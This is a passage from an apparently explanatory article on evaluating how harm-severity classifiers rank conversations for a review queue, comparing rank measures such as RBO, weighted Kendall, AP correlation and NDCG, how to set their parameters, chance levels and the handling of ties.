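Z scores 0.778 because eight of the nine ranks in the average are perfect. At each of them, the items above are in the right order, because A isn't among them. Only rank 10 contributes 0. Ranking W scores 0.371 because J is wrongly above every other conversation, which lowers the contribution of all nine ranks. Used this way, AP correlation penalizes a false alarm at the top much more than a missed case at the bottom. Z's score is also higher than its Kendall correlation of 0.6, which misleadingly suggests that the errors are among the mild conversations.

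An evaluator can reverse the roles by going down the human list and counting, for each conversation, how many of those that humans consider worse also rank above it on the classifier's list. Z and W then exchange scores, so Z gets 0.371 and W gets 0.778. X and Y score the same in both directions because each only swaps two conversations, so an evaluator who checked only X and Y would not notice the problem.

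Yilmaz and colleagues also define a symmetric version, which averages the two directions, for cases where neither list is the correct one. It gives both Z and W a score of 0.575. Any symmetric measure must score these two rankings equally, because swapping the two lists turns the miss into the false alarm. Symmetry is unnecessary in a validation study, where human labels are the reference, and a team that worries mainly about misses should compute the measure going down the human list.

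### Weighted Kendall correlation

Kendall's correlation can also keep all its pairs and give each one a weight. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, does this by giving each item a weight of 1/rank and adding the weights of the two items in a pair:

weight of a pair = 1/*i* + 1/*j*

weighted τ = (weight of pairs in the right order − weight of pairs in the wrong order) / total weight

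That formula applies when there are no ties. For ten conversations, the total weight of all pairs is 26.36. Ranking X has three wrong pairs, at ranks 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. Their weights are 1.50, 1.33 and 0.83, which add up to 3.67, so X scores 1 − 2 × 3.67/26.36 = 0.722. The weights of ranking Y's three wrong pairs add up to only 0.67, so Y scores 0.949.

Vigna adds the weights rather than multiplying them mainly because multiplying would put almost no penalty on swapping the first and last items. In the list of ten, the pair of A and J weighs 1.1 if the evaluator adds the weights and 0.1 if they multiply them. The pair of B and C weighs 0.83 with addition and 0.17 with multiplication. Multiplication would therefore penalize confusing the second- and third-worst conversations more than ranking the mildest above the worst, which makes no sense for severity.

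The ranks in the formula can come from either list. When the data has no correct ranking, Vigna's default is to compute the correlation with each list's ranks and average the two results. Z and W both score 0.444 this way. If the ranks come from the human list alone, Z scores 0.171 and W scores 0.717. Z scores low because all nine of its wrong pairs involve A, which now has the largest weight. Of the order-based measures here, this version most sharply separates a missed worst case from a scrambled top three.

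AP correlation belongs to the same family. It weights each pair only by the rank of the lower item in the list the evaluator goes down, which is why one severe conversation at the bottom of the classifier's list lowers the score so little.

Vigna tested the measure on about four million Wikipedia pages, using several formulas for how central a page is in the network of links. Two of them, closeness and harmonic centrality, agree almost exactly on 89% of the pages. On the rest, closeness gives far too high a score to pages that are almost cut off from the network. Its top entry was Kharqan Rural District, while the top entry for harmonic centrality was the United States. Kendall's correlation between the two was 0.92, the highest in the comparison, but the weighted version was 0.28. Many severity classifiers are in a similar position, since they can agree with human judgment on a large number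 of ordinary items while the top of their ranking is badly wrong.

The results of the same experiment depended heavily on how fast the weights fell. When they fell only logarithmically, the results were almost the same as Kendall's. When they fell with the square of the rank, all the sensible formulas correlated at about 1.00 with one another, so the measure no longer distinguished them. Vigna considers RBO's exponential weights reasonable for very short lists, or when only the first few items matter, but too steep for comparing huge lists.

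For a review queue, weights of 1/rank count low ranks too heavily. In a list of 10,000 conversations, ranks 101 to 10,000 hold 47% of the weight, although nobody reads them. Vigna proposes a version for top-*k* lists in which every item after rank *k* has a weight of zero. A pair with one item in the top *k* is weighted by that item alone, and a pair with neither item in the top *k* does not count. If the ranks come from human judgment, this version would keep every comparison between a severe conversation and a mild one and drop the comparisons among mild ones. Vigna leaves the analysis of it to future work.

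### NDCG

All the measures so far use only the order of the conversations, so confusing a death threat with an insult costs the same as confusing two similar threats at the same ranks. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also uses how severe each conversation is. The evaluator converts every human grade into a number called a gain, discounts the gain by the rank at which the classifier put the item, and adds up the results:

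DCG = Σ gain of the item at rank *i* / log<sub>2</sub>(*i* + 1)

NDCG = DCG of the classifier's order / DCG of the best possible order

Suppose humans give A a grade of 4, B a 3, C a 2, D and E a 1 each, and the other five conversations a 0. Two common ways to convert grades to gains are linear, which uses the grade itself, and exponential, which uses 2<sup>grade</sup> − 1. The table uses exponential gains, which are 15, 7, 3, 1 and 1 for A through E.

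| Rank | Discount factor | Best order | Ranking X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A: 15 | C: 3 |
| 2 | 0.631 | B: 7 | B: 7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | C: 3 | A: 15 |
| 4 | 0.431 | D: 1 | D: 1 |
| 5 | 0.387 | E: 1 | E: 1 |
| **DCG** | | **21.73** | **15.73** |

X scores 15.73/21.73, or 0.724. With linear gains it scores 0.870, because A's gain is then only twice C's instead of five times. Y scores 1 either way, since H, I and J have a gain of zero, so their order has no effect.

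The conversion can change which error scores worse. With exponential gains, the miss in ranking Z scores 0.651 and the false alarm in W scores 0.690. With linear gains, Z scores 0.823 and W scores 0.730. A false alarm lowers NDCG only by pushing every severe conversation down one place, which matters relatively more when the gains are closer together.

Z's scores are high for a list that puts the worst conversation last. The logarithmic discount falls so slowly that A still earns 29% of its gain at rank 10 and would earn 15% even at rank 100. For this reason, evaluators often count only the first *k* ranks. With exponential gains and a cut-off after three ranks, Z's score drops to 0.449, while X still scores 0.713.

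Gains also imply how many mild cases equal one severe case. With linear gains, four conversations of grade 1 count as much as one of grade 4 at the same rank. Clarke and colleagues recount that a researcher objected to such equivalences between relevance grades in search as early as 1995, and that a later crowdsourcing study cast doubt on the usual conversion of grades to gains. The objection is stronger for severity, because few people would accept any number of insults as equal to one credible threat.

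Another weakness of NDCG is that it ignores order within a grade. If all ten severe conversations have the top grade, a classifier gets the same score whichever of them it puts first. Clarke and colleagues replaced NDCG with a measure they call compatibility, which is the highest RBO between the system's order and any ideal order that fits the human judgments. When assessors had ordered the best few answers by comparing them side by side, compatibility detected significant improvements between modern search systems that NDCG would have missed. Those improvements were in the order of answers near the top, which matches the problem of ordering severe cases. However, compatibility, like RBO, does not use the size of the differences between items.

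### Comparing a set with a ranking

People can put ten conversations in order of severity, but not 10,000, so an evaluator might have them order only the ten severe ones and check whether the classifier ranks those the same way. The resulting score can be misleading if the evaluator drops all the other conversations from the list. Classifier 1, from the comparison of AUC values, put the ten severe conversations at ranks 101 to 110. If those ten were in the right order among themselves, it would score a perfect 1 on every measure above, although reviewers who read the top 100 conversations would see none of them.

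The evaluator should therefore keep the classifier's full list. RBO does not require the two lists to have the same members, so it can compare the human list of ten with the classifier's list of 10,000. Classifier 1 would have zero agreement at each of the first ten depths.

Often there is no human order at all, only a set of conversations that people labelled severe. Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, sort such problems by whether the system's output and the reference are each a set or a ranking. A classifier's ranking against a human set is the most familiar combination, and precision at *k* and average precision both belong to it. So does rank-biased precision, which uses the same impatient reader as RBO:

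rank-biased precision = (1 − *p*) × Σ *p*<sup>*r*−1</sup>

The sum covers the severe items only, and *r* is each one's rank on the classifier's list.

If humans label A, B and C as severe and *p* is 0.8, rankings X and Y both score 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.128, or 0.488. No measure could separate X from Y, because the labels don't show which of the three items is worst. Since 0.488 is the highest possible score for three severe items, an evaluator who wants a scale that ends at 1 should divide by it. Z then scores 0.793 and W scores 0.800.

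Rank-biased precision separates the two classifiers that had the same AUC. With *p* set to 0.99 and scores again expressed as a share of the maximum, classifier 1 scores 0.37 and classifier 2, which ranked nine of the ten severe conversations at the top, scores 0.90. Like average precision, the measure gives no special weight to the rank where reviewers stop, so classifier 1 still gets a fair amount of credit.

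The reverse combination arises when humans have ranked the cases but the classifier only flags some of them, as when it triggers an action at a threshold. *Rank-Biased Quality Measurement for Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2024) introduced rank-biased recall for this. The formula is the same, except that the sum covers the flagged items and *r* is each one's rank on the human list. For example, if one classifier flags conversations A, B and D out of the ten and another flags B, C and D, plain recall of the three worst (A, B and C) is 2/3 for both. Rank-biased recall with *p* at 0.8 is 0.462 for the first and 0.390 for the second, or 95% and 80% of the maximum for three flags.

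Flagging more conversations can raise this score but never lower it, and a classifier that flagged all ten would get the highest possible score. Rank-biased recall is therefore a fair comparison only when the classifiers flag the same number of conversations or when precision is reported alongside it.

The 2024 work also proposed rank-biased alignment, which compares two rankings by giving each item a weight based on the average of its two ranks. When both lists have the same members, it penalizes differences in order very little. In ranking X, A, B and C all have an average rank of 2, so the weights hardly change, and X scores 0.991 as a share of the maximum, compared with 0.998 for Y. Even Z scores 0.950. The measure may suit lists that share few items, because an item missing from one list adds nothing to the score, but it is a weak test of order on a shared validation set.

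### The measures side by side

The values below use *p* = 0.8 for measures that require *p*. Rank-biased precision is reported as a share of its maximum, with A, B and C as the severe set.

| Measure | X (top three reversed) | Y (bottom three reversed) | Z (worst case last) | W (mildest case first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall, unweighted | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Overlap of the top 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
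| Finite RBO | 0.686 | 0.990 | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| AP correlation, down the classifier's list | 0.556 | 0.923 | 0.778 | 0.371 |
| AP correlation, down the human list | 0.556 | 0.923 | 0.371 | 0.778 |
| Weighted Kendall, average of both lists' ranks | 0.722 | 0.949 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Weighted Kendall, human ranks | 0.722 | 0.949 | 0.171 | 0.717 |
| NDCG, exponential gains | 0.724 | 1 | 0.651 | 0.690 |
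| NDCG, linear gains | 0.870 | 1 | 0.823 | 0.730 |
| Rank-biased precision | 1 | 1 | 0.793 | 0.800 |

Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the measures have different minimum values and random orderings score differently on each. For example, X's scores of 0.686 on RBO and 0.724 on NDCG do not mean that it did better on NDCG. Every measure that weights the order of all ten conversations puts Y first, but some of them put Z last, others put W last, and the symmetric ones score the two equally.

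The next table lists what an evaluator has to supply for each measure and what the result leaves out.

| Measure | What it needs | Uses the size of severity differences? | Symmetric? | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the top *k* | The first *k* items of each list | No | Yes | Order within the top *k*, and everything below it |
| RBO | Two orders, which may have different members, and *p* | No | Yes | Whether an error is a miss or a false alarm; almost everything far down the list if *p* is small |
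| AP correlation | Two complete orders of the same items | No | Only if averaged over both directions | Most of the harm from one severe item far down, if the evaluator goes down the classifier's list |
| Weighted Kendall | Two complete orders of the same items, and a rule for the weights | No | Only if averaged over both lists' ranks | The rank at which reviewers stop, unless the weights end there |
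| NDCG | Human grades, a gain for each grade and the classifier's order | Yes | No | Order among items with the same grade |
| Rank-biased precision | A human set of severe items, the classifier's order and *p* | No | No | Which of the severe items are worst |
| Rank-biased recall | A human order, the set of items the classifier flags and *p* | No | No | The classifier's own order, and the cost of flagging too much |

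## Setting the parameters from the decision the classifier serves

Most of these measures have a parameter whose value can change which classifier scores higher. But the decision the classifier serves usually determines that value in advance, as it does here for the 10,000 conversations.

| What the team knows | What it fixes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read 100 conversations a day | *k* | 100 |
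| Reviewers read 100 on average but stop at varying points | *p* | 1 − 1/100 = 0.99 |
| The team can tolerate 100 false alarms a day | Partial AUC limit | 100/9,990, or 1% |
| The team considers a severe case 24 times as bad as a mild one | NDCG gains | 24 and 1 |

### How far reviewers read

The reviewers' working hours determine *k*. Two reviewers who each work five hours a day and spend six minutes on each conversation can read 100 conversations a day. If the test data covers a week, the evaluator should take the top 100 from each day rather than the top 700 from the week, because reviewers can't use Monday's spare hours to read Friday's conversations.

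Precision at *k* assumes that the reader has a fixed reading budget, as *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) points out. Rank-biased precision instead assumes that after each item the reader continues to the next with a fixed probability *p*, called the persistence. The reader gets through 1/(1 − *p*) items on average, so persistence values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 correspond to 5, 10 and 20 items, and a budget of 200 items corresponds to 0.995.

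It also helps to know how much of the score depends on the first few ranks. Because an item counts at every depth from its own rank down, the early ranks have more influence than the weights of the early depths suggest. Dragnev (2024), in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, studied what RBO scores to expect from unrelated lists, and Dragnev's summary of that work includes the formula for the share of RBO's weight on the first *d* ranks:

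share = 1 − *p*<sup>*d*−1</sup> + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *d* × [ln(1/(1 − *p*)) − Σ *p<sup>i</sup>*/*i*], with *i* from 1 to *d* − 1

For the first rank alone the sum is empty, so at *p* = 0.8 the share is 0.25 × ln 5, or 40%.

| *p* | Average reading depth | Weight on rank 1 | Weight on ranks 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 40% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 26% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 16% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5% | 27% |
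| 0.995 | 200 | 3% | 17% |

At each of these values, the ranks down to the average reading depth carry about 85% of the weight. The formula is for an endless list. On a list of ten conversations, the first ten ranks carry all the weight.

In the running example, reviewers read 100 conversations, which suggests a *p* of 0.99. But only ten are severe, and the table shows that at 0.99 the first ten ranks hold about a quarter of RBO's weight. An evaluator who cares whether reviewers reach the severe cases and also whether the worst of the ten come first should measure the two separately, using rank-biased precision with *p* at 0.99 for the first and RBO with a smaller *p* for the second.

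If logs exist, the evaluator can estimate *p* from behaviour. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) estimated *p* at about 0.9 from average click-through rates on search results. A safety team could record how far down the ranking its reviewers get each day and set *p* to 1 − 1/(average depth).

But this model of a reader fits some teams badly. With *p* at 0.99, half of readers stop by rank 69 and 37% continue past rank 100. If a team reads 80 to 120 conversations every day, recall averaged over those depths describes its work much better than any value of *p*.

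Software defaults are a poor substitute for this reasoning. PyTerrier's *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*, part of a toolkit for search experiments, sets *p* to 0.99 by default. That could suit someone reading 100 search results. With ten conversations, it gives all ten depths almost equal weight, so the score for ranking X, which reverses the three worst conversations, rises from 0.686 at *p* = 0.8 to 0.844.

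### False alarms and relative harm

The false positive limit is the number of false alarms the team can tolerate divided by the number of non-severe conversations. A threshold for suspending accounts needs a stricter limit than the 1% used for the review queue. If the appeals staff can correct 20 wrongful suspensions a day and there are 9,990 non-severe conversations a day, the limit is 20/9,990, or about 0.2%.

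A limit this strict needs a large test set. With 500 non-severe conversations, 0.2% is a single conversation, so the partial AUC depends on whichever one the classifier happened to rank highest.

To set the NDCG gains, a team can ask the people responsible for the queue how many mild cases they would leave unread to be sure of reading one severe case. The team can roughly check the answer against the survey by Jiang and colleagues, in which Americans rated the worst content almost 15 times as severe as clickbait. The exponential gains in the earlier example also ran up to 15, but that number came from the formula, 2<sup>4</sup> − 1, and not from any judgment of harm.

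People will rarely agree on an exact ratio, so it helps to find the ratio at which the higher-scoring ranking changes. Suppose A is severe, B and C are moderate, D and E are mild, and the gains for moderate and mild cases are 8 and 1. Ranking W, which puts a harmless conversation first, scores higher than ranking Z, which puts A last, only if the gain for a severe case is above about 17. Two colleagues who prefer gains of 20 and 50 don't need to settle their disagreement, since both would choose W.

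### Weights chosen for stable rankings

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses such weights to score medical advice from AI systems. Its benchmark has 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists, plus ten variants of each. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on whether a doctor should take them and how much harm a mistake could do. The main score is an F1 in which mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. One omission that could cause severe harm therefore lowers recall as much as 24 that could cause mild harm.

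Wu and colleagues tried a grid of weights, ranked the AI systems under each setting and used Kendall's correlation to compare each ranking with those under neighbouring settings. They took the ratio from the lowest weights at which the correlation reached 0.95, and did not ask anyone how bad the harms are.

This has advantages. No one can justify choosing 8 over 9, so a benchmark whose results depended on that choice would be of little use. A fixed search rule also makes it harder to pick weights that favour a particular company's model.

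Stability is a weak reason for a value judgment, though, because weights that give opposite rankings can both be stable. Suppose one system makes a single severe error and another makes ten moderate ones. If moderate errors have a weight of 8 and severe errors 24, the second system has the larger penalty, 80 to 24. If the severe weight is 100 instead, the first system does, 100 to 80. Changing 24 to 25 or 100 to 101 doesn't affect either ranking. Very large severe weights are especially stable because severe errors then decide almost everything. Choosing the lowest weights that pass the stability test limits the drift toward large weights, but the result still depends on which systems were tested. A different set of systems could produce a different ratio, although the harm to patients would be the same.

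The largest weight also falls on the least certain label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that judgments of severe harm are noisy, and they counted an action as severe only if all three physicians did. If one of the three chose moderate, the weight fell from 24 to 8. They also report the share of cases with a potentially severe error, which ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across models. That figure needs no weights, and a safety team should report its equivalent. To set the weights, it is better to ask people for the ratio first and then use a search like this one to see how much the result depends on it.

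### Ranking by what review can change

All of these settings assume that reviewers should read the worst cases first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that they should read the cases where review does the most good. They score each AI-generated answer as:

review value = risk × fixability × impact / cost

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, and fixability is how readily a reviewer could correct it from the available evidence.

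They tested the idea on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. With time to review 144 answers, a queue sorted by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unread, and one sorted by review value left 60.0%. Neither could leave less than 60% unread, because 144 is 40% of the 360 wrong answers. But the risk queue contained about 43 wrong answers that fixed rules could repair, while the review-value queue contained about 102. After repair, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained with the risk queue and 71.6% with the review-value queue.

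Another of their results matters more for a severity queue. When Park and colleagues weighted the unread wrong answers by impact, the review-value queue did worse, leaving 66.8% of the harm unread compared with 54.9%. It had filled up with minor, easily fixed errors because of the impact values they assigned to each type of error. The last column below replaces their values of 1, 2 and 3 with the 1, 8 and 24 from the medical benchmark.

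| Type of error | Impact | Fixability | Impact × fixability | With impacts of 1, 8 and 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reversed direction | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Unsupported addition | 2 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 3.36 |
| Overstated scope | 2 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Wrong conclusion | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 4.80 |

At equal risk, their scale ranks a wrong number above a wrong conclusion, even though wrong conclusions are the most harmful type. The steeper scale reverses that order. Anyone who multiplies severity by fixability therefore needs a severity scale with realistic ratios, because with a scale from 1 to 3, fixability can determine the ranking.

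The general point still applies to conversations. A user who describes a plan for tomorrow should probably be reviewed before one who describes an equally grave act from last year. But the experiment gave credit only for automatic repairs, not for escalating a case, which is often the purpose of a safety review. It also involved no human reviewers. A team that adopts review value should keep the severity score separate and test it against severity labels. Otherwise, the team can't tell whether a conversation ranked low because the classifier missed the harm or because nobody could do anything about it.

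### What a random order would score

A score means little without the score that luck would produce. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), which used RBO to compare rankings by people and by language models, notes that the measure has no established ranges for interpreting a value. The chance level is easy to derive for complete lists without ties. If the order is random, each of the first *d* items on one list has a probability of *d*/*n* of being among the first *d* on the other, so the expected agreement at depth *d* is *d*/*n*. Averaging over the depths gives:

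expected RBO = average depth, using RBO's weights / *n*

The RBO expected by chance is the average depth divided by the number of items. In a long list the average depth is 1/(1 − *p*), so chance agreement is negligible. With 1,000 items, the expected RBO is 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 for *p* at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and Dragnev's simulations produced almost exactly those values. Chance agreement is much larger in short lists, with an expected RBO of 0.38 for ten conversations with *p* at 0.8, and (1/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3, or 0.67, for three items with equal weights.

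The other measures have chance levels too. These are for the ten conversations, with the same settings as in the earlier comparison:

| Measure | Average score of a random order |
|---|---|
| Kendall, AP correlation, weighted Kendall | 0 |
| Overlap of the top 3 | 0.30 |
| Finite RBO, *p* = 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Rank-biased precision, as a share of its maximum | 0.55 |
| NDCG, exponential gains | 0.56 |
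| NDCG, linear gains | 0.65 |

Ranking X's RBO of 0.686 is therefore about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Ranking W's NDCG of 0.730 with linear gains is only 0.08 above the 0.65 that a shuffled list would average.

### A study of harm rankings

Chance levels matter a great deal in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), one of the few studies to use RBO for judgments of harm. Seventeen pairs of students gave three small language models prompts that tended to elicit harmful text. After cleaning, the data had 984 prompts with three responses each. The students ranked the harmful responses to each prompt from 1 (least harmful) to 3 (most harmful) and gave harmless ones 0. Three larger models then ranked the responses in the same way.

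| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | 0.70 |

Atil and colleagues conclude that the larger models agree with one another but do not perform as well as human raters. On 85 prompts that experts also ranked, the agreement score between students and experts was 0.66, while the models' scores with the experts were between 0.44 and 0.57.

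The paper describes *p* backwards. It says a higher *p* puts more importance on the top ranks, but as Corsi and Urbano explain, the definition has a small *p* doing that and a large one flattening the weights. The study then sets *p* close to 1 so that every label counts equally. This fits the correct definition and removes the emphasis that *p* can add to the top ranks, but some emphasis remains. With three untied items and equal weights on the depths, the first rank still carries 61% of the weight because it counts at all three depths.

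The chance level of 0.67 assumes three untied items, but the appendix shows that the data often had ties. Measured against that level, all three models would agree with students less than a random order does, and students and experts would be no better than chance. Students could not tie two harmful responses, but every harmless response got a 0. They judged 42%, 39% and 51% of the three small models' responses harmless, an average of 1.32 harmless responses per prompt. For the average to be that high, at least 16% of the prompts must have had two or three zeros.

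The paper does not explain how its calculation treated those zeros, and it links to no code. If the program broke ties in a fixed order, such as always listing the same small model first, two raters would agree more often by accident, and chance agreement would be above 0.67. If it left harmless responses out of the lists, chance agreement could be far lower. For example, two raters who each flag one of three responses at random would agree a third of the time. The published figures therefore don't show whether the scores of 0.53 to 0.60 are better or worse than chance. The finding that the models agree more with one another than with students is more reliable, provided that the same program computed every score. Even then, some of the difference could come from how often each rater used 0, since the students found more responses harmful than the models did.

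Atil and colleagues could have estimated the chance level of RBO by shuffling labels. For each prompt, a program randomly reassigns one rater's labels among the three responses, so that 3, 0, 0 might become 0, 3, 0, and recalculates RBO with the original code. The average over many shuffles is the chance level for those data, because the shuffled labels contain the same zeros and the code treats ties the same way. Any evaluator who reports a top-weighted measure on short lists can do this in a few minutes.

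### Fixing the values in advance and reporting a range

The evaluator should write down each parameter and the reason for it before seeing any scores, then choose a range around it that reflects the team's uncertainty. If next year's budget could be 50 to 200 conversations, the report should include recall at 50, 100 and 200. An example with ten conversations shows why it is useful to vary *p* as well. Ranking V below puts the worst conversation first but the second- and third-worst last (A, D, E, F, G, H, I, J, B, C).

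| *p* | 1/(1 − *p*) | Random order | Ranking X | Ranking V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.374 | **0.739** |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.38 | **0.686** | 0.664 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.46 | **0.777** | 0.673 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.51 | **0.816** | 0.683 |

The winner changes from V to X at a *p* of about 0.78. This reflects a real difference between the rankings, because someone who reads one conversation should prefer V, which starts with A, and someone who reads three should prefer X, whose top three are the three worst. In the table, X's score also rises with *p* partly because the chance level rises.

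Park and colleagues usefully report how much their result depends on the fixability numbers, which they had set by hand. They shifted the two components of each number at random and repeated the comparison. Sorting by review value still left fewer errors after repair in all trials with shifts of up to 0.1, in 94.3% with shifts of up to 0.2, and in 84.3% with shifts of up to 0.3. They also report that raising all the components by 0.2 makes review value slightly worse than risk alone, at 88.8% to 88.1%.

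Testing a range of values for one parameter can still miss a reversal in which classifier scores higher. Of the two classifiers with the same AUC, classifier 2 has the higher rank-biased precision at a *p* of 0.99 and also at 0.995, where it scores 0.90 to classifier 1's 0.61. But classifier 1 has the higher recall once reviewers can read 110 conversations a day. A team that can review exactly 100 a day should choose classifier 2, but if it expects to hire another reviewer, the report has to state that classifier 1 would then be the better choice.

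## Handling ties in human grades and classifier scores

The rank measures so far have assumed that every conversation has a unique rank on both lists. This is rarely true of real labels, because all ten severe conversations get the top grade on a four-grade scale, and many classifiers output grades too. Even search engines, whose scores can take almost any value, produce many ties. Corsi and Urbano examined the web search systems entered in TREC between 2009 and 2014 and found ties in the results of 77% of them. On average, 26% of the documents shared a score with others, in groups of about 12.

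If an evaluator ignores ties, the software still puts tied items in some order, often by identifier, and returns a score. Corsi and Urbano found that sorting by identifier inflates RBO, because the tied items then appear in the same order on both lists, which counts as agreement. The treatment of ties changed RBO by more than 0.01 in about 12% of 9,256 pairs of search rankings with ties.

### Equal, or in an unknown order

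A tie can mean that two items are equally severe, or that one is worse and nobody knows which. Two conversations graded "severe", the highest grade, usually differ in severity, but the scale has no higher grade for the worse one. Ties among harmless conversations are more likely to be real, so one list can contain both kinds. For the worst cases, evaluators should normally assume that the order is unknown.

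When raters compare pairs, the form can offer "equally severe" and "can't tell" as separate answers. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make a similar distinction when comparing two responses on five pass-or-fail criteria. The correct answer was "equal" if the results were identical and "underdetermined" if each response won on some criteria. Six open-weight models, which did not reason before answering, correctly labelled all 289 pairs with identical results but picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model picked the same response in both presentation orders, that response had won on more criteria, although the instructions prohibited majority voting. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments.

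Severity rubrics leave similar conflicts unresolved, such as whether a case with greater physical danger is more severe than one with a more vulnerable victim. A language model that breaks such ties may be applying a rule that no human chose. Better reasoning can't fix this, because the rubric doesn't specify how to weigh one factor against the other.

### Three versions of RBO

Ties cause a problem for RBO when a depth falls inside a tied group. If A, B and C share the first three places, it is unclear which of them belong in the top two. Corsi and Urbano describe three solutions, called w, a and b.

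The w-version treats tied items as level, like runners who share second place. The whole group counts as soon as the depth reaches its first rank, so a list can have more than *d* items at depth *d*:

agreement (w) = 2 × items in both sets / (size of the human set + size of the classifier's set)

The a- and b-versions treat the order as unknown. They give each item a share, which is the fraction of possible tie-breaks that put it in the first *d* places. For a group that occupies ranks *t* to *b*, each item's share is 0 before depth *t*, 1 from depth *b* on, and (*d* − *t* + 1)/(*b* − *t* + 1) in between. If *h* is an item's share on the human list and *m* its share on the classifier's list, the formulas are:

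agreement (a) = Σ*hm* / *d*

agreement (b) = Σ*hm* / (√Σ*h*² × √Σ*m*²)

The a-version equals the average agreement over all ways of breaking the ties. When there are ties, the b-version divides the same sum by a smaller number to correct for the information they remove. Without ties, all three versions equal ordinary RBO.

In the smallest example, humans tie A and B for first place and the classifier ranks B first. At depth 1, A and B each have a share of ½ on the human list, and B has a share of 1 on the classifier's list.

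| Version | Calculation at depth 1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| w | 2 × 1/(2 + 1) | 0.667 |
| a | (½ × 1)/1 | 0.5 |
| b | ½/(√(¼ + ¼) × √1) | 0.707 |

At depth 2, all three give 1.

Corsi and Urbano recommended w when tied items are truly equal and a when their order is unknown. They suggested b when the order is unknown and the evaluator wants to correct for the lost information. With b, a list compared with itself always scores 1.

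Later that year, Corsi and Urbano changed their advice about the b-version of rank-biased overlap. In *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?* (2024), they "strongly discourage" it because it rewards two lists for tying the same items. In one of their examples, a tied list compared with itself scores 1, although the average over tie-breaks is 0.8 and the worst case is 0.694. Two other lists score 0.869, although no way of breaking the ties gives more than 0.831. They make the same objection to the b-version of Kendall's correlation, which R, SciPy and MATLAB compute by default. Evaluators who report a Kendall correlation should therefore name the version.

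The choice also matters for the ten conversations. Suppose people grade A, B and C severe, D and E moderate, F and G mild, and H, I and J harmless. Ranking X reverses A, B and C, and ranking Y reverses H, I and J. The table shows finite RBO with *p* = 0.8.

| Version | Ranking X | Ranking Y | A classifier that gives the same grades as humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.827 | 0.827 | 1 |
| a | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
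| b | 0.858 | 0.858 | 1 |

X scored 0.686 and Y scored 0.990 against a full human order, but they score the same against grades because each only rearranges conversations within a grade. No classifier can score above 0.764 on the a-version here, so an evaluator should report that maximum next to the score.

The last column is the best argument against the a-version, since a classifier that matches every human grade scores only 0.764. That score is reasonable if the aim is to test the order of a review queue, because somebody still has to decide whether to read A or C first, and neither set of grades ranks one above the other. If the aim is to test whether the grades match, a table of human grades against classifier grades is more useful than a rank measure.

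### How far tie-breaking can move the score

An average doesn't show how much the score depends on the unknown order of the tied items. In their follow-up, Corsi and Urbano give a method for finding the lowest and highest RBO that any tie-break can produce. A typical TREC ranking has too many possible orders to try them all.

To find the lowest score, the method places each tied item that appears on both lists as late as possible on one list and as early as possible on the other. That delays the match and leaves late places free for other items. To find the highest score, it goes down both lists and picks the tied items that produce the most matches at each depth. Corsi and Urbano checked the method against every possible order for 100,000 artificial pairs of lists, but did not prove that it always works.

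For two short lists in their paper, RBO could be anywhere from 0.337 to 0.711, with an average of 0.47. The lowest and highest scores differed by more than 0.01 in about 14% of the TREC comparisons with ties. For rankings X and Y with the four grades, RBO ranges from 0.635 to 1.

One of their examples resembles the decision whether to switch to a cheaper classifier. A research group had built a faster version of its search system and wanted to know whether the results had stayed nearly the same, which Corsi and Urbano defined as an RBO of at least 0.99. Of 50 queries, 44 met this threshold when scored by the average RBO over tie-breaks, and 37 did when scored by the lowest possible RBO. Human relevance judgments showed that the quality of the results had changed on just one query. The lowest possible RBO was therefore a very cautious guide, though it did identify queries worth checking by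 hand.

The bounds also don't show which scores between them are likely. *A Probabilistic Account of the Uncertainty Due to Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Chládek, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, estimates the whole distribution of possible scores. An item starts to count towards RBO at the later of its two ranks, so Chládek calculates the probability of each possible later rank for every item. The method then combines the items as if they were independent, discarding some combinations that no real ranking could produce. On 150,000 artificial pairs of lists with 6 to 29 items, the estimated averages were close to the true ones, but the estimated range was always at least as wide as the real one. Chládek recommends using only the bounds unless an evaluator needs to know, for example, the range that contains 95% of the scores.

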